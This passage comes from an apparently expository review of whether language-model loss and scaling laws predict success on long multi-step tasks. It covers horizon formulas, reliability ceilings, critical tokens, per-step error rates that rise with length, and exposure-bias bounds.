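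*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining (2026)* found that models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve of average accuracy against loss. The average covered five tests of reading and common sense. The models scored near chance on harder tests, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K and the programming problems in HumanEval, so the researchers measured their loss on the reference answers instead. For the tests closest to long, multi-step work, the paper therefore shows that a model's loss predicts its loss on the reference answers, not its accuracy.

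A stronger version of the optimistic view is that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings, as long as they were trained on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this idea in *Small-Scale Experiments* and credit it to earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If this is true, loss is a good index of ability even for skills that nobody has tested. But it does not give the shape of the curve that links loss to any particular skill, and Lourie and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot predict abilities in advance. The idea is also hard to reconcile with the split between random seeds that Zhao and colleagues observed, unless the lucky and unlucky models also differed in loss on their training data.

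The condition about training data matters in practice because developers change their data from one model to the next. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from different families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, by loss on ordinary web text and by accuracy on each of six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The correlation between the loss ranking and the test rankings averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

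They then measured how well the models predicted each token of solutions written by stronger models. They combined 80 statistics, such as how often the right token was among the model's top five, and gave more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. The combination ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81 on tests they had not used to choose the weights. The probabilities that a model gives to tokens evidently contain a lot of information about its accuracy, but the average loss on general text omits much of it.

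Patel and colleagues also tested forecasting on one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Forecasts from loss missed by 5.9 percentage points on average over ten tasks, compared with 2.4 points for forecasts from the token-level statistics. The loss-based errors ranged from 0.1 points on the easier ARC questions to 13.1 on ARC Challenge. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, the loss-based curve fitted the early data well but missed the final accuracy by 9 points.

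Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how often a simple curve predicts accuracy from loss. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictions. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge.

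The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web collection looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Results also varied between studies. Of the ten tasks included in two separate studies, three behaved differently in each. For example, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose steadily in one study and went up and down in the other.

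Models can still improve on the tasks outside the 39%, although the figure is sometimes quoted as if they did not. A task on which accuracy suddenly jumps, for example, counts as irregular even though the models make far fewer errors after the jump. Some trends were also hard to see because the models had very similar losses. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might overcome these difficulties.

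In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a language model's later accuracy from the early part of its training run. The network used the model's past accuracy and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though it used the true later loss rather than a forecast.

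They also built a version that received the average probability of the right token and another that received only past accuracy. In the paper's breakdown of ten common benchmarks, the version with the average did worse on eight. So the average may add little or nothing once a forecaster knows how accurate a model has been so far.

A forecast that is off by two points is good enough to distinguish a model that will score 60% on an exam from one that will score 70%. Long tasks need much finer forecasts, because two points is the whole difference between a step error rate of 2% and one of nearly zero. Few of these studies looked at tasks that models get right more than 99% of the time, the range in which long tasks become feasible.

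### Does every task have a reliability ceiling?

Even if errors keep falling with loss, they might stop at some level above zero. Majumdar's point that scale cannot supply information missing from the prompt rests on a theorem about each task's reliability ceiling, defined as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the entropy of the output, or its uncertainty before anyone sees the prompt. I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If eight outputs are equally likely and the prompt narrows them down to two equally likely ones, H(Y) is 3 bits, the prompt removes 2 of them, and R* is 2/3.

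The proof uses a standard result, the data processing inequality. A model receives only the prompt, so its output cannot contain more information about the target than the prompt does. R* is a share of information, not a success rate. In the example, R* is 2/3, but even a perfect model can guess the target correctly only half the time.

Majumdar exempts some tasks, such as arithmetic and formal proofs. R* is 1 on these tasks, so the theorem does not rule out perfect performance. The running sum belongs with these tasks because the prompt contains all its numbers.

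Computer programs are less straightforward. If a thousand equally good programs meet a specification and the target is one of them picked at random, the prompt leaves about 10 bits of uncertainty. R* calculated on the raw text is then below 1, even for a model whose programs always work. As in the case of the four friends, a harmless choice counts as uncertainty. Majumdar treats programs that do the same thing as the same output, which brings R* back to 1 for a fully specified program.

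Majumdar also gives a lower limit on the chance of failure:

chance of failure ≥ [H(Y) − log(2M)] / (n log V) − R*

Here M is the largest number of possible targets for which one output could count as correct, n is the number of tokens in the output and V is the vocabulary size. Majumdar notes that the limit is trivial when the output is nearly determined. For fully checkable tasks it is always trivial, because H(Y) can never exceed n log V. The fraction is therefore less than 1, and subtracting an R* of 1 makes the result negative.

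The irreducible loss in the scaling laws does not set a minimum for the step error rate, because it is an average over all kinds of text. It can be 1.82 nats for web text as a whole and still be zero for the answers to arithmetic problems.

Benchmark results roughly fit this picture. Majumdar looked for benchmarks on which the best models had bunched together, a sign that progress had stalled. Most of the writing benchmarks had stalled well short of full marks, while the mathematics benchmarks that had stalled all had near-perfect top scores. Scores on writing also depend on how people judge it, so this comparison illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it.

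Many real tasks have checkable answers but incomplete prompts. For example, a request to fix a program may omit the version of a library the program uses. Majumdar shows that extra context can raise the ceiling by as much as the missing information had lowered it. If the answer is certain once all the relevant facts are known, the ceiling can rise to 1. An agent may get those facts by opening the right file or running a test, so the ceiling on its first guess need not apply to its final answer.

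Models may still fall short of a ceiling of 1. In a separate result about long outputs, Majumdar assumes that every token has at least a fixed chance ε of an unacceptable error, and concludes that an output of n tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εn). This bound is close to LeCun's formula and depends on the same unknown, the error rate per token. On a fully checkable task, the reliability ceiling allows ε to be arbitrarily small, but it doesn't determine how quickly ε falls as models grow.

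## From one step's error to success on a long task

Even if we knew exactly how the step error rate falls with model size, we would need another calculation to predict success on long tasks, because a long task can fail at any step. The usual method solves LeCun's formula for task length, which makes slow progress on single steps look like very fast progress on long tasks. It also assumes that the error rate per step stays the same however long the task is, but recent experiments contradict this.

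### The horizon formula

Let p be the step accuracy, which is 1 minus the step error rate. Sinha and colleagues start from much the same assumptions as LeCun, so a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. To find the longest task that succeeds at a required rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms. This gives H ln p = ln s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, H is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

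| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Success rate on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 1 step | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 10 steps | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 105 steps | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 90% |

When p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the step error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the horizon ten times longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by the same factor for every model. The 90% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1.4% of it.

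### Small gains and long horizons

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. Raising step accuracy from 80% to 81% lengthens the 50% horizon from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while raising it from 98% to 99% lengthens the horizon from 34 steps to 69. When p is close to 1, a small gain in p lengthens the horizon by about 0.69/(1 − p)² times the gain, so the same gain adds far more steps for a model that is already very accurate.

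They also calculate the step accuracy a model would need if its horizon started at one step and doubled with each generation. Generation t, counting from zero, needs an accuracy of 2^(−1/2^t), so the first eight generations need 50%, 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9%, 98.9% and 99.5%. The gain per generation shrinks from 21 percentage points to about half a point, which would look like progress had nearly stopped to someone who saw only the accuracies, even though the horizon keeps doubling and reaches 128 steps.

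The arithmetic is right, but the speed-up comes from measuring progress by accuracy. The same eight models have error rates of 50%, 29%, 16%, 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Each doubling of the horizon requires roughly halving the error rate, and the formula does not make the next halving easier than the last. Razied offered this same fact in support of LeCun. When a test score is flat, the horizon may be growing fast or may have stopped growing.

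These cases are hard to distinguish with short tests. If a model makes no errors in 1,000 independent test steps, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Its 50% horizon could then be anything from about 230 steps upwards.

### Joining the horizon to the scaling laws

Scaling laws can give only an illustrative estimate of how the horizon grows with model size, because nobody has shown that step error rates fall in proportion to any part of the loss. If they do fall in proportion to a part that scales as N^−a, where N is the number of parameters, then the horizon grows as N^a, and doubling it takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters.

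| Step error rate falls in proportion to | Exponent a | Horizon with 100 times the parameters | Growth needed to double the horizon | Growth needed for ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | × 1.4 | about 9,100 times | about 14 trillion times |
| Excess loss, lower exponent of Videau and colleagues | 0.13 | × 1.8 | about 200 times | about 50 million times |
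| Parameter term of excess loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | × 4.8 | about 8 times | about 900 times |

Larger models would hardly help with long tasks in the first row, but would help a good deal in the last. Using the corrected exponent of 0.348 changes the 8 in the last row only to about 7. The choice between total loss and excess loss therefore matters far more than any refinement of the horizon formula.

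The last two rows assume unlimited training data. Under the corrected 2022 fit, increasing parameters and data tenfold each cuts the excess loss by 56%, which would make the horizon about 2.3 times as long. Doubling the horizon would take about seven times as much of each, and therefore about 50 times as much computation, since training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

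Step errors could also fall faster than the excess loss. If they fell in proportion to its square, doubling the horizon would take less than three times as many parameters, again with unlimited data. But some errors may not depend on size at all. If a model of any size gets 0.1% of steps wrong because its instructions leave something out, its 50% horizon cannot exceed 693 steps.

### The same task or a longer one

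When the error rate per step, ε, is small, the chance of completing n steps is close to exp(−nε). This approximation depends only on nε, the average number of errors to expect in the task.

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises the success rate to 90%, and a second tenfold cut raises it to 99%. But if users respond to each cut by attempting a task ten times longer, the expected number of errors per task, nε, stays at 1 and the success rate stays at 37%.

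Completing a task reliably is also much harder than completing it half the time. Raising the success rate on a fixed task from 50% to 99% requires a per-step error rate 69 times lower. With an exponent of 0.34, this would take a model about 250,000 times larger, whereas doubling the 50% horizon would take one 8 times larger.

### Which tokens can ruin an answer?

So far n has counted steps, but LeCun's n counts tokens, and many tokens can hardly ruin an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay*, by Mikhail Arbuzov and colleagues, builds a reply to LeCun on this point. They divide an answer's n tokens into k key tokens, on which its correctness depends, and n − k others. With separate error rates for each group,

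P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Suppose 9% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, the error rate on them is 1%, and the other tokens are never wrong. The answer is then correct 40% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula with a 1% error rate on every token gives 0.004%.

That is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential. If key tokens stay at 9% of the total, the formula is the same as LeCun's with an error rate of about 0.09% per token. The decay is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k may grow like the square root or the logarithm of n, or stop growing. The table shows the effect, with each case starting from 90 key tokens in a 1,000-token answer.

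| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| As the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| As the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The table also assumes that the other tokens are never wrong. If one in 10,000 of them ruined the answer, the 22% would drop to about 0.001%. The gentler curves therefore hold only if e_non falls so fast that the total number of such errors stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates. Loss does fall with position in human text, but that doesn't measure errors in a model's own long answers.

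The best-supported part of the argument is that few tokens depend strongly on distant text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the probability a model gives each token when it sees all the preceding text and when it sees only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the full context raised the log probability by more than 2 (more than a sevenfold increase in probability) for fewer than 10% of tokens. Loss on tokens of this kind had a correlation of 0.96 in absolute value with models' scores on a set of long-document tests, while loss on all tokens had almost no relationship with the scores.

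The percentage depends on the definition. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applies a similar test to the same collection but allows the short context up to 4,096 tokens, and only 1.42% of tokens pass. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counts any improvement. In almost all its settings, doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens.

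A token that depends on distant text does not necessarily decide whether an answer is right. In "7 + 5 = 12", the 12 depends only on the few tokens before it, but getting it wrong can ruin a long calculation. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of ranking different styles of short written reasoning. Measures that emphasized tokens dependent on long context had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary loss per token had 0.82. This shows that the tokens that depend on long context can differ from the tokens that decide the answer, but because the reasoning was short, it does not count against the method on long documents.

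Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*. They took correct solutions by five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to grade-school math problems. At each position in a solution, they replaced the token with the model's second choice and let the model finish, then did the same with its third choice. They called a token critical if both replacements led to a wrong final answer. Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, and most of the critical tokens were numbers in all three models they examined more closely.

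This supports the idea that a small share of tokens is decisive, at least in short arithmetic problems. The number of critical tokens may also grow more slowly than the length of the solution, since solutions of about 90 tokens had roughly 8 to 10 critical tokens and solutions of about 230 had roughly 16 to 22. But the short and long solutions came from different models with different styles, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when one model takes on a longer problem. Ruan and colleagues also found that models were about as confident on critical tokens as on the rest. This is hard to square with the assumption that errors are much more common on critical tokens, although confidence on solutions that turned out correct is only a rough guide to error rates.

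The other evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite is weaker. They infer that the number of key tokens is effectively bounded from systems that compress the context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. Those systems show that a model can manage with a small part of its *input*, but they don't show how many tokens of a long *output* can ruin it. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the 17.9 points that one model gained on a mathematics test when researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. That gain is also compatible with LeCun's formula, because if 40% of samples are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer usually wins the vote.

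The slow growth of k is a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on a single benchmark, and that they based their decay curves on supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data. The hypothesis may be reasonable for an essay that keeps returning to a few facts, but it cannot hold for the running sum, where every new turn adds a number that the model can get wrong. Counting steps instead of tokens already leaves out most of the harmless tokens, so the horizon formula is unchanged for tasks like this.

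### Does the error rate stay constant?

LeCun's formula, p^n, needs a weaker assumption than independence. The chance of a flawless run doesn't depend on what happens after a first error, so the formula is exact if the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far) is the same at every step and in every task.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) fits p^N to each model's results on each type of task, and warns that the formula tends to overestimate sustained accuracy because an error corrupts the context for later steps. Corruption that follows an error can make a failed run worse, but it can't make flawless runs rarer. If flawless runs are rarer than the formula predicts, the hazard rate must be rising for some other reason.

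Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all tasks have a step error rate of 0.1% and the other half 10%. The average success rate over 10 steps is then 67%. If every task had the same constant error rate, that figure would imply 2% success over 100 steps. The true figure is 45%, because the easy tasks still succeed about 90% of the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can make the hazard rate appear to fall during a task even when it is constant or rising within every task. A slow decline in success is therefore not evidence that a model becomes more reliable as it works.

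Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy fell faster than the constant-rate formula predicts. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, repetitive tasks to do without tools. The tasks included replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics using a small set of rules. They usually tested about 100 problems at each length. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short problems and then collapsed as they got longer, and the formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Mixing easy and hard problems can only slow the decline, so it can't explain this result. The error rate per step must have risen with the length of the problem.

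Hou and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the error rate on a one-step problem and α is the factor by which the error rate per step grows with each step added to the problem. If α is 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. Their fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a value near the bottom of that range matters in a long task. With β₀ = 0.0005 and α = 1.02, a 50-step problem succeeds 94% of the time. A constant error rate would then predict 77% at 200 steps, but the formula gives less than 1%.

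Splitting a problem into parts is another way to check whether the error rate per step is constant. If it is, and splitting adds no errors, doing 100 steps as two separate lots of 50 doesn't improve the chance of success, because p^50 × p^50 = p^100, where p is the chance of getting one step right. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the symbol strings, solve the parts in separate prompts and combine the results, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less when it also had to track an overall sign-like factor, because it often introduced errors into correct parts while combining them.

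Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another, with every result kept to a single digit. The first 24 steps of each 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Zhao ran each of 100 problems eight times at both lengths on Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. The first 24 steps were all correct in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step task. If the error rate in the shorter runs had stayed constant, 76% of the longer runs would have been correct through all 48 steps, but only 72% were correct through step 24.

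The model did even worse on the second half of the longer task. Success over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if steps 25 to 48 had been as reliable as the first 24. The results replicated on new problems. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first 48 by 32 points.

Most of the difference on Qwen3-8B seems to come from the longer input. In a later experiment, success on the first 24 steps was 9.5 points lower in the longer task. Lengthening the lists of numbers in the prompt lowered success by 11.5 points and asking for more steps lowered it by only 1.3, while a change in the wording of the instructions offset part of the drop. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the effect. So at least part of the rise in the error rate does not come from the model's own earlier mistakes.

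Researchers have not settled the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention, the part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it closely fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on most of the repetitive tasks they tried. Hou and colleagues instead model the steps as interfering with one another at random, but say their data establish only the faster-than-exponential decline, not its cause.

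If the error rate rises with task length, better single-step accuracy lengthens the horizon much less than the table of scaling exponents suggests. In the example with β₀ = 0.0005 and α = 1.02, the 50% horizon is about 123 steps. Cutting β₀ tenfold with α unchanged lengthens it to about 212 steps, not 1,230. The exact figure depends on the formula, and Hou and colleagues found that several others fit about as well. With one of them, exp[−(N/N₀)^γ], the same tenfold cut would make the horizon about three times longer if γ were 2. Larger models would gain horizon in proportion to their single-step accuracy only if their error rate also did not rise with task length.

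## What the loss says about a model that builds on its own output

Researchers measure loss on a model's predictions of what comes next in text that people wrote, but in use the model continues text it wrote itself. They call this mismatch exposure bias.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* reports that mistakes earlier in a multiplication answer affect how well a model predicts the last digit, even though the correct last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. When Llama 2-13B multiplied two five-digit numbers and wrote the whole answer itself, its average confidence in the correct last digit was 0.13. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits correctly, it rose to 0.43. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55. But part of the gain may arise because supplying all but the last digit also gives the model a better clue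 to where the answer ends.

### The quadratic bound

The classic worst-case result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learned to play a racing game and Mario Bros. this way. A program might learn from a driver who always stays near the middle of the road, so that the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. If the program turns too far even once, it has no examples to follow and may make a mistake at every step until it crashes.

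Let e be the program's average error rate in the situations that the expert meets, and let each wrong step cost at most one point. Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps the program's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²e

With an error rate of e per step, the chance of a slip in T steps is at most Te, and one slip can spoil at most T steps, so the average number of wrong steps is at most T²e. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if slips had no knock-on effects. At 1,000 steps the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows all 1,000 to be wrong.

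Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks do show this quadratic growth. They cite a formula by Kääriäinen for one such case, and it fits a very simple task in which a model must write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on by always writing the opposite of the previous digit. If the model repeats a digit by mistake, every later digit is wrong until a second mistake corrects the sequence. With an error rate of 1%, the model gets about 0.5 digits wrong on average in a sequence of 10, and about 29 in a sequence of 100.

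In the digit task, the model follows the rule correctly after its mistake, so all the later damage is carried over from that mistake. In the driving example, the first mistake makes new ones more likely, as self-conditioning does. The quadratic bound covers both cases because it assumes the worst outcome at every step after the first mistake.

Nothing that happens after a model's first error can change the chance of a flawless run, so exposure bias matters only when a partly wrong result still has some value or when the model could have recovered.

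The total extra penalty need not grow with the square of T when mistakes are recoverable. Suppose an expert who took over after any wrong action could keep the extra penalty from that action below u points. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra penalty is then at most uTe, where e is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. To lower that error rate, they let the program act, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. Pretraining on human text has no such stage. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is closer, since the model trains on text it wrote.

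### What a low loss guarantees

The loss contains more information than a count of errors, and it gives the best theoretical case for optimism. By the chain rule, the divergence between human text and the model's own text over T tokens is exactly Td, where d is the excess loss per token. (The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log of the ratio between the true probability of a human text and the probability the model gives it.) A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

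total variation distance ≤ √(Td/2)

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. If 3% of human articles contradict themselves and the distance between human and model articles is 0.1, at most 13% of the model's articles do. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to study generated text.

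A loss measured on human prefixes can also limit what happens when the model continues its own output. To depart from human-like text, the model must at some point follow a human-like prefix with a token that people would rarely choose there, and any tendency to do this raises the loss at that prefix. The tokens after that point don't affect the bound, because it already counts the whole text as different.

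The guarantee is valid but too weak to be useful at realistic losses. For it to guarantee a distance below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, d must be below 0.00002 nats. The corrected 2022 fit gives an excess loss of 0.06 nats for a model with a trillion parameters, and by the same fit, reaching 0.00002 would take nearly ten more tenfold increases in both parameters and data. At 0.06 nats, the bound exceeds 1 after 33 tokens and rules out nothing beyond that point, because total variation distance can never exceed 1.

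A related guarantee looks more like LeCun's formula. Suppose every human solution to some kind of problem is correct, and d is the excess loss per token on those solutions. Sorting all texts into "correct" and "incorrect" cannot increase the divergence, so an answer of T tokens sampled from the model is correct with probability at least e^(−Td), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The guaranteed horizon at 50% success is therefore about 0.69/d tokens, and halving the excess loss doubles it.

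| Excess loss per token (nats) | Longest text with distance guaranteed below 0.1 | Guaranteed horizon at 50% success, if all human solutions are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | less than 1 token | about 5 tokens |
| 0.06 | less than 1 token | about 12 tokens |
| 0.001 | 20 tokens | about 690 tokens |
| 0.00002 | 1,000 tokens | about 35,000 tokens |

Mathematics alone supports the part of the hopeful reply to LeCun shown in the last column, and exposure bias cannot weaken that part. However, a scaling law fitted to web text does not give the excess loss on correct solutions, which could be much lower or higher than on web text.

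Real models do far better than these guarantees, largely because much of the excess loss is harmless. In the earlier example, the model that gives "tea" and "coffee" 50% each has an excess loss of 0.02 nats. None of its choices is a mistake, but over 1,000 such choices, anyone who counted the words could almost always tell the model's text from human text.

A model that matches human text also reproduces human mistakes. If 5% of the long calculations that people write contain a wrong sum, a model with no excess loss will get 5% of them wrong too. The output of a model that never made mistakes would differ measurably from human text. The guarantee also applies only to the mix of prompts on which researchers measured the loss, and only when the sampler draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities.

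### Bounds that do not grow with length

One can also bound the error using the number of training examples instead of the loss a model has reached. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reconsidered the quadratic bound for programs trained with log loss, the loss that language models use. They found that under certain conditions the bound no longer depends on the length of the task.

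The log losses of a demonstration's steps add up to the negative log probability of the whole demonstration, so training selects the candidate program that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. Known results about this kind of selection limit how far the program's complete runs can differ from the expert's. The limit depends on the numbers of demonstrations and candidate programs, but not on the number of steps.

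The next part of the proof deals with exposure bias, which comes from the shift from the expert's prefixes to the program's own. The program and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that the program departs from the expert somewhere when acting alone equals the chance that it would disagree somewhere along the expert's run.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the program's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

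8R ln(2K/δ) / m

Here m is the number of demonstrations, K is the number of candidate programs, R is the largest total reward for one run, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, a maximum reward of 1 and δ at 1%, about 15,300 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1%, whether each demonstration has 10 steps or 10,000.

The result needs several conditions:

- One of the candidates must match the expert exactly.
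- The program must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, ln K grows with the length of the task.
- The total reward must have a fixed maximum, such as one point for a correct final answer. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to length, though still not with its square.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's choices vary, as a human writer's do, and every step earns a point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove that no other learning method avoids this in general.

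K is also enormous for a real language model. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the formula would require about nine trillion demonstrations. Adding parameters raises that number, although it also makes it more likely that some setting matches the expert. The theorem shows that length alone does not force errors to multiply, but it doesn't show that any existing model keeps them from multiplying.

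Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider, but they did increase it in a language task that required closing brackets in the right order. The expert network had to become more complex to handle longer bracket sequences, so the longer task was also harder to learn. Many long tasks that people give to language models are probably also harder to learn than short ones.

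### When no model fits exactly

No network of practical size reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, so the first of those conditions fails for language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on next-token loss may then select a model much worse than the best one available. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over complete texts and the true one, which is small when the two are nearly the same. In the worst case, the selected model's error exceeds the best model's by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

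*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. Each text is a string of T zeros and ones, and the model has one adjustable setting. In nearly all contexts the correct text is a series of fair coin flips, but in one context out of T it is all ones. Raising the setting makes ones much more likely in the rare context and very slightly more likely in the others.

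With the setting at zero, the model is perfect except in the rare context. But each rare text adds to the loss at all T of its tokens, so minimizing the loss moves the setting to its maximum. For texts of 10,000 tokens, this raises the probability of a one from 50% to 73% in the rare context, which makes the model somewhat more accurate on one text in 10,000. It also raises the probability in the common context from 50%, which was correct, to 50.25%. The resulting error is noticeable in almost every text, because an ordinary text then contains about 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000, a shift of half a standard deviation.

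In this example, the model with the lowest loss is not the one whose complete texts are closest to the real ones. More data would not change this, and exposure bias is not the cause, because no token depends on the ones before it.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a different selection method could keep the factor constant, but it needs an impractical amount of computation. They also prove that any training objective that adds up token-by-token losses can lead to a factor proportional to T. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method that reduces the factor to about √T for simple models with two possible tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the factor would be roughly 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Under a standard but unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient method that returns a model of the same kind can do better in general.

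These are worst cases for models much simpler than transformers. A larger network should be able to match human text more closely, which would shrink the error that these factors multiply, but the theorems do not show how fast.

### Tests on generated text

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how errors accumulate in a language model. They had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia stood in for a human writer. They defined regret as the total gap between the two models' predictions on text the first model had generated.

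They then compared these measures with perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average step error on human text, but at only 0.40 with regret per token. The first figure was almost inevitable, because the two quantities differ only by a constant. The second suggests that the loss reflected little of the accumulation. But the correlations are across different lengths of text from one small model, so they can't show whether models with lower loss accumulate less error.

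Comparing sampling procedures gives clearer evidence that the loss cannot determine how much error accumulates. When the sampler always picked the most probable token, accumulation added 61% to the error expected without it. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities added 39%, and a more random setting added 25%. When it always picked the most probable token, GPT-2 got stuck repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. The network and its loss on human text were the same in every case.

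Another test uses entropy, here the model's uncertainty about the next token as it writes. If the model's own text resembled human text, this uncertainty would on average match its loss on human text. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity on human text was 23.7, but the corresponding figure for its own long texts was 61.2. This is like going from a choice among 24 equally likely words to a choice among 61. They also showed that in the worst case a model with very small excess loss can still drift in this way, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) repeats the point.

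Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the drift fades with size in four families of models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. They measured the gap between the entropy of the model's text and its loss on the human continuation, and fitted a power law relating this gap to model size.

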